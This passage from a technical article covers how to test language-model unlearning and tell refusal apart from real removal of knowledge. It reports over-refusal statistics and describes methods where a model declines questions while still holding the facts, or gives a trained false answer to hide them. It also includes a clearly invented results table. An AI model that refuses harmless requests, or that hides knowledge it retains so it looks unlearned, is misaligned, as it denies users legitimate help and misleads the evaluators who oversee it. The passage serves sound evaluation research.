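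*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering ten countries, counts irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Seven models built for particular countries gave few unsafe answers, but four of them gave irrelevant or incoherent replies more often than they refused. Counting these replies as refusals would have made the models' safety training look better than it was.

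### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A model that refuses every request satisfies the refusal relation, so testers add the opposite relation, that a model should still answer a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Refusing such a request is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program.

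For a pair of requests like this, the outputs should differ. All the content moderation relations in Cho and colleagues' catalogue require the output to stay the same after a change, but relations for some other tasks require it to differ, for example after adding a negation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) also uses changes that should alter the output. Its benchmark contains 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and some of the unsafe prompts are safe ones with the part that made them harmless changed or removed. Its labels also separate partial from full refusals, which helps with answers that decline one part of a request and offer a useful alternative.

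Harmless context can also cause over-refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) placed text about a supreme court before harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. For prompts about violence, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 15 to 40 percent in French and from 13 to 54 percent in German.

Over-refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In *ORFuzz* (2025), ten models declined an average of 64 percent of 1,855 harmless requests, which a program had found by searching for requests that models would wrongly decline. On ordinary medical questions in nine languages, *HealMed* (2026) found refusal rates below 0.5 percent for all four models it checked.

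The counterpart in unlearning is that facts related to the forget set should survive:

s_U(t(r)) ≥ s_O(t(r)) − ε, for every retained question r and every transformation t in the suite

The symbols mean the same as in the relation for removal claims. In the Ilva Renn example, a model that declines every question containing Renn's name hides the birthplace but also fails to say which opera Renn wrote. Deciding whether a request is harmless takes judgment, whereas the developer's records show whether a document is in the retain set.

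A system can do well on both kinds of refusal test without removing anything. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a method that turns the forget set into written rules about forbidden topics. A filter or the model's instructions then apply the rules to each question. With Qwen3-14B, the filter declined 94 to 96 percent of WMDP questions and only 3 percent of questions from the general MMLU exam. A simpler filter declined 47 to 76 percent of the WMDP questions and 28 percent of the MMLU questions. The model keeps all of its knowledge, although Pan and Wang call the method unlearning.

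### Telling refusal from removal

To tell whether a model is refusing or lacks the knowledge, a tester can sort its replies into refusals, wrong answers and correct answers, adding a group for incoherent replies if there are many, and compare the counts with those of a retain-only model. The retain-only model can't know the removed facts, but it will usually attempt an answer if its training taught it to answer similar questions. A model that has lost the facts should therefore give many wrong answers and refuse about as often as the retain-only model.

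As in the priming experiments, a model can score low because it rarely answers or because it lacks most of the answers. The tester can separate the two causes by supplying the start of an answer, such as "Ilva Renn was born in", and measuring the probability the model then gives to "Tartu". If the tester measured from the start of the reply, a model that refuses would give the answer a low probability even if it still held the knowledge.

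Suppose a developer wants to remove 200 facts about composers and tries two methods, which produce models A and B. All the results below are invented.

| Check | Original | Retain-only | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 2 | 20 | 192 | 24 |
| Answers wrongly | 18 | 175 | 4 | 172 |
| Answers correctly | 180 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct when answering | 91% | 3% | 50% | 2% |
| Mean probability of the correct answer, given the start of an answer | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
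| Declines 200 questions about composers invented for the test | 22 | 20 | 26 | 23 |
| Answers 200 questions about related retained facts correctly | 178 | 176 | 131 | 171 |

Models A and B each answer 4 of the 200 direct questions correctly, or 2 percent, so a test that counts only correct answers can't distinguish them. But A answers only eight questions and gets four right. If it guessed as well as the retain-only model, it would get four or more of the eight right less than once in 10,000 tries. A might answer only the questions that are easiest to guess, though. The probabilities are better evidence because they cover all 200 facts. A's residual access is (0.70 − 0.04) / (0.82 − 0.04) = 0.85, compared with 0.01 for B, so A still holds most of the facts but declines to give them.

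Questions about invented composers provide another check, because none of the models has the answers. Model A declines 13 percent of these questions but 96 percent of those about the removed facts, so it must distinguish the removed subjects from invented ones. It may have learned only which names to avoid, so this doesn't prove that it still holds the facts. It also answers far fewer questions about related retained facts than the retain-only model does, which suggests that it refuses to give some facts it should still give.

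Model B behaves much like the retain-only model. A tester should still look at its wrong answers, because some methods train a model to give a particular false answer. If B names the same wrong city every time while the retain-only model's guesses vary, B may have learned a replacement answer that hides the original fact. Relearning could then help show whether B still holds the fact.

A refusal test would rank the two models in the opposite order. Model A declines 96 percent of the questions and B only 12 percent, although B's answers reveal no more of the facts than the retain-only model's. For hazardous subjects, a judge that only checks whether the model attempted an answer would also count B's wrong answers as failures. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) avoids this mistake by labeling refusal and harm separately, since a response that doesn't refuse may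 still give no real help.

### What an unlearning test can reuse

Testers can reuse much of the machinery of a refusal suite, but not its pass criterion or most of its requests.

| Part of a refusal suite | Use for unlearning |
|---|---|
| Rewording, translation and changes of style | Reusable if the original model can still answer the transformed question |
| Encoded requests | Reusable only if the original model can decode and answer them |
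| Persuasive arguments | Usable as primers if they contain no hint of the answer |
| Paired harmless requests | The pairing is reusable, but the questions must come from the retain set |
| Harmful requests | Mostly unsuitable, because many ask the model to write something rather than state a fact |
| Judge model | Needs new instructions and the correct answers, so that it can recognize the removed fact |
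| Pass criterion | Not reusable, because declining doesn't show that the fact is gone |

The two kinds of suite also select their source questions differently. A refusal suite starts from requests the model under test declines and looks for versions it answers. An unlearning suite should start from questions the original model answers, whether or not the unlearned model declines them. If a tester kept only the questions the unlearned model declined, the suite would miss facts that the model still gives when asked directly.
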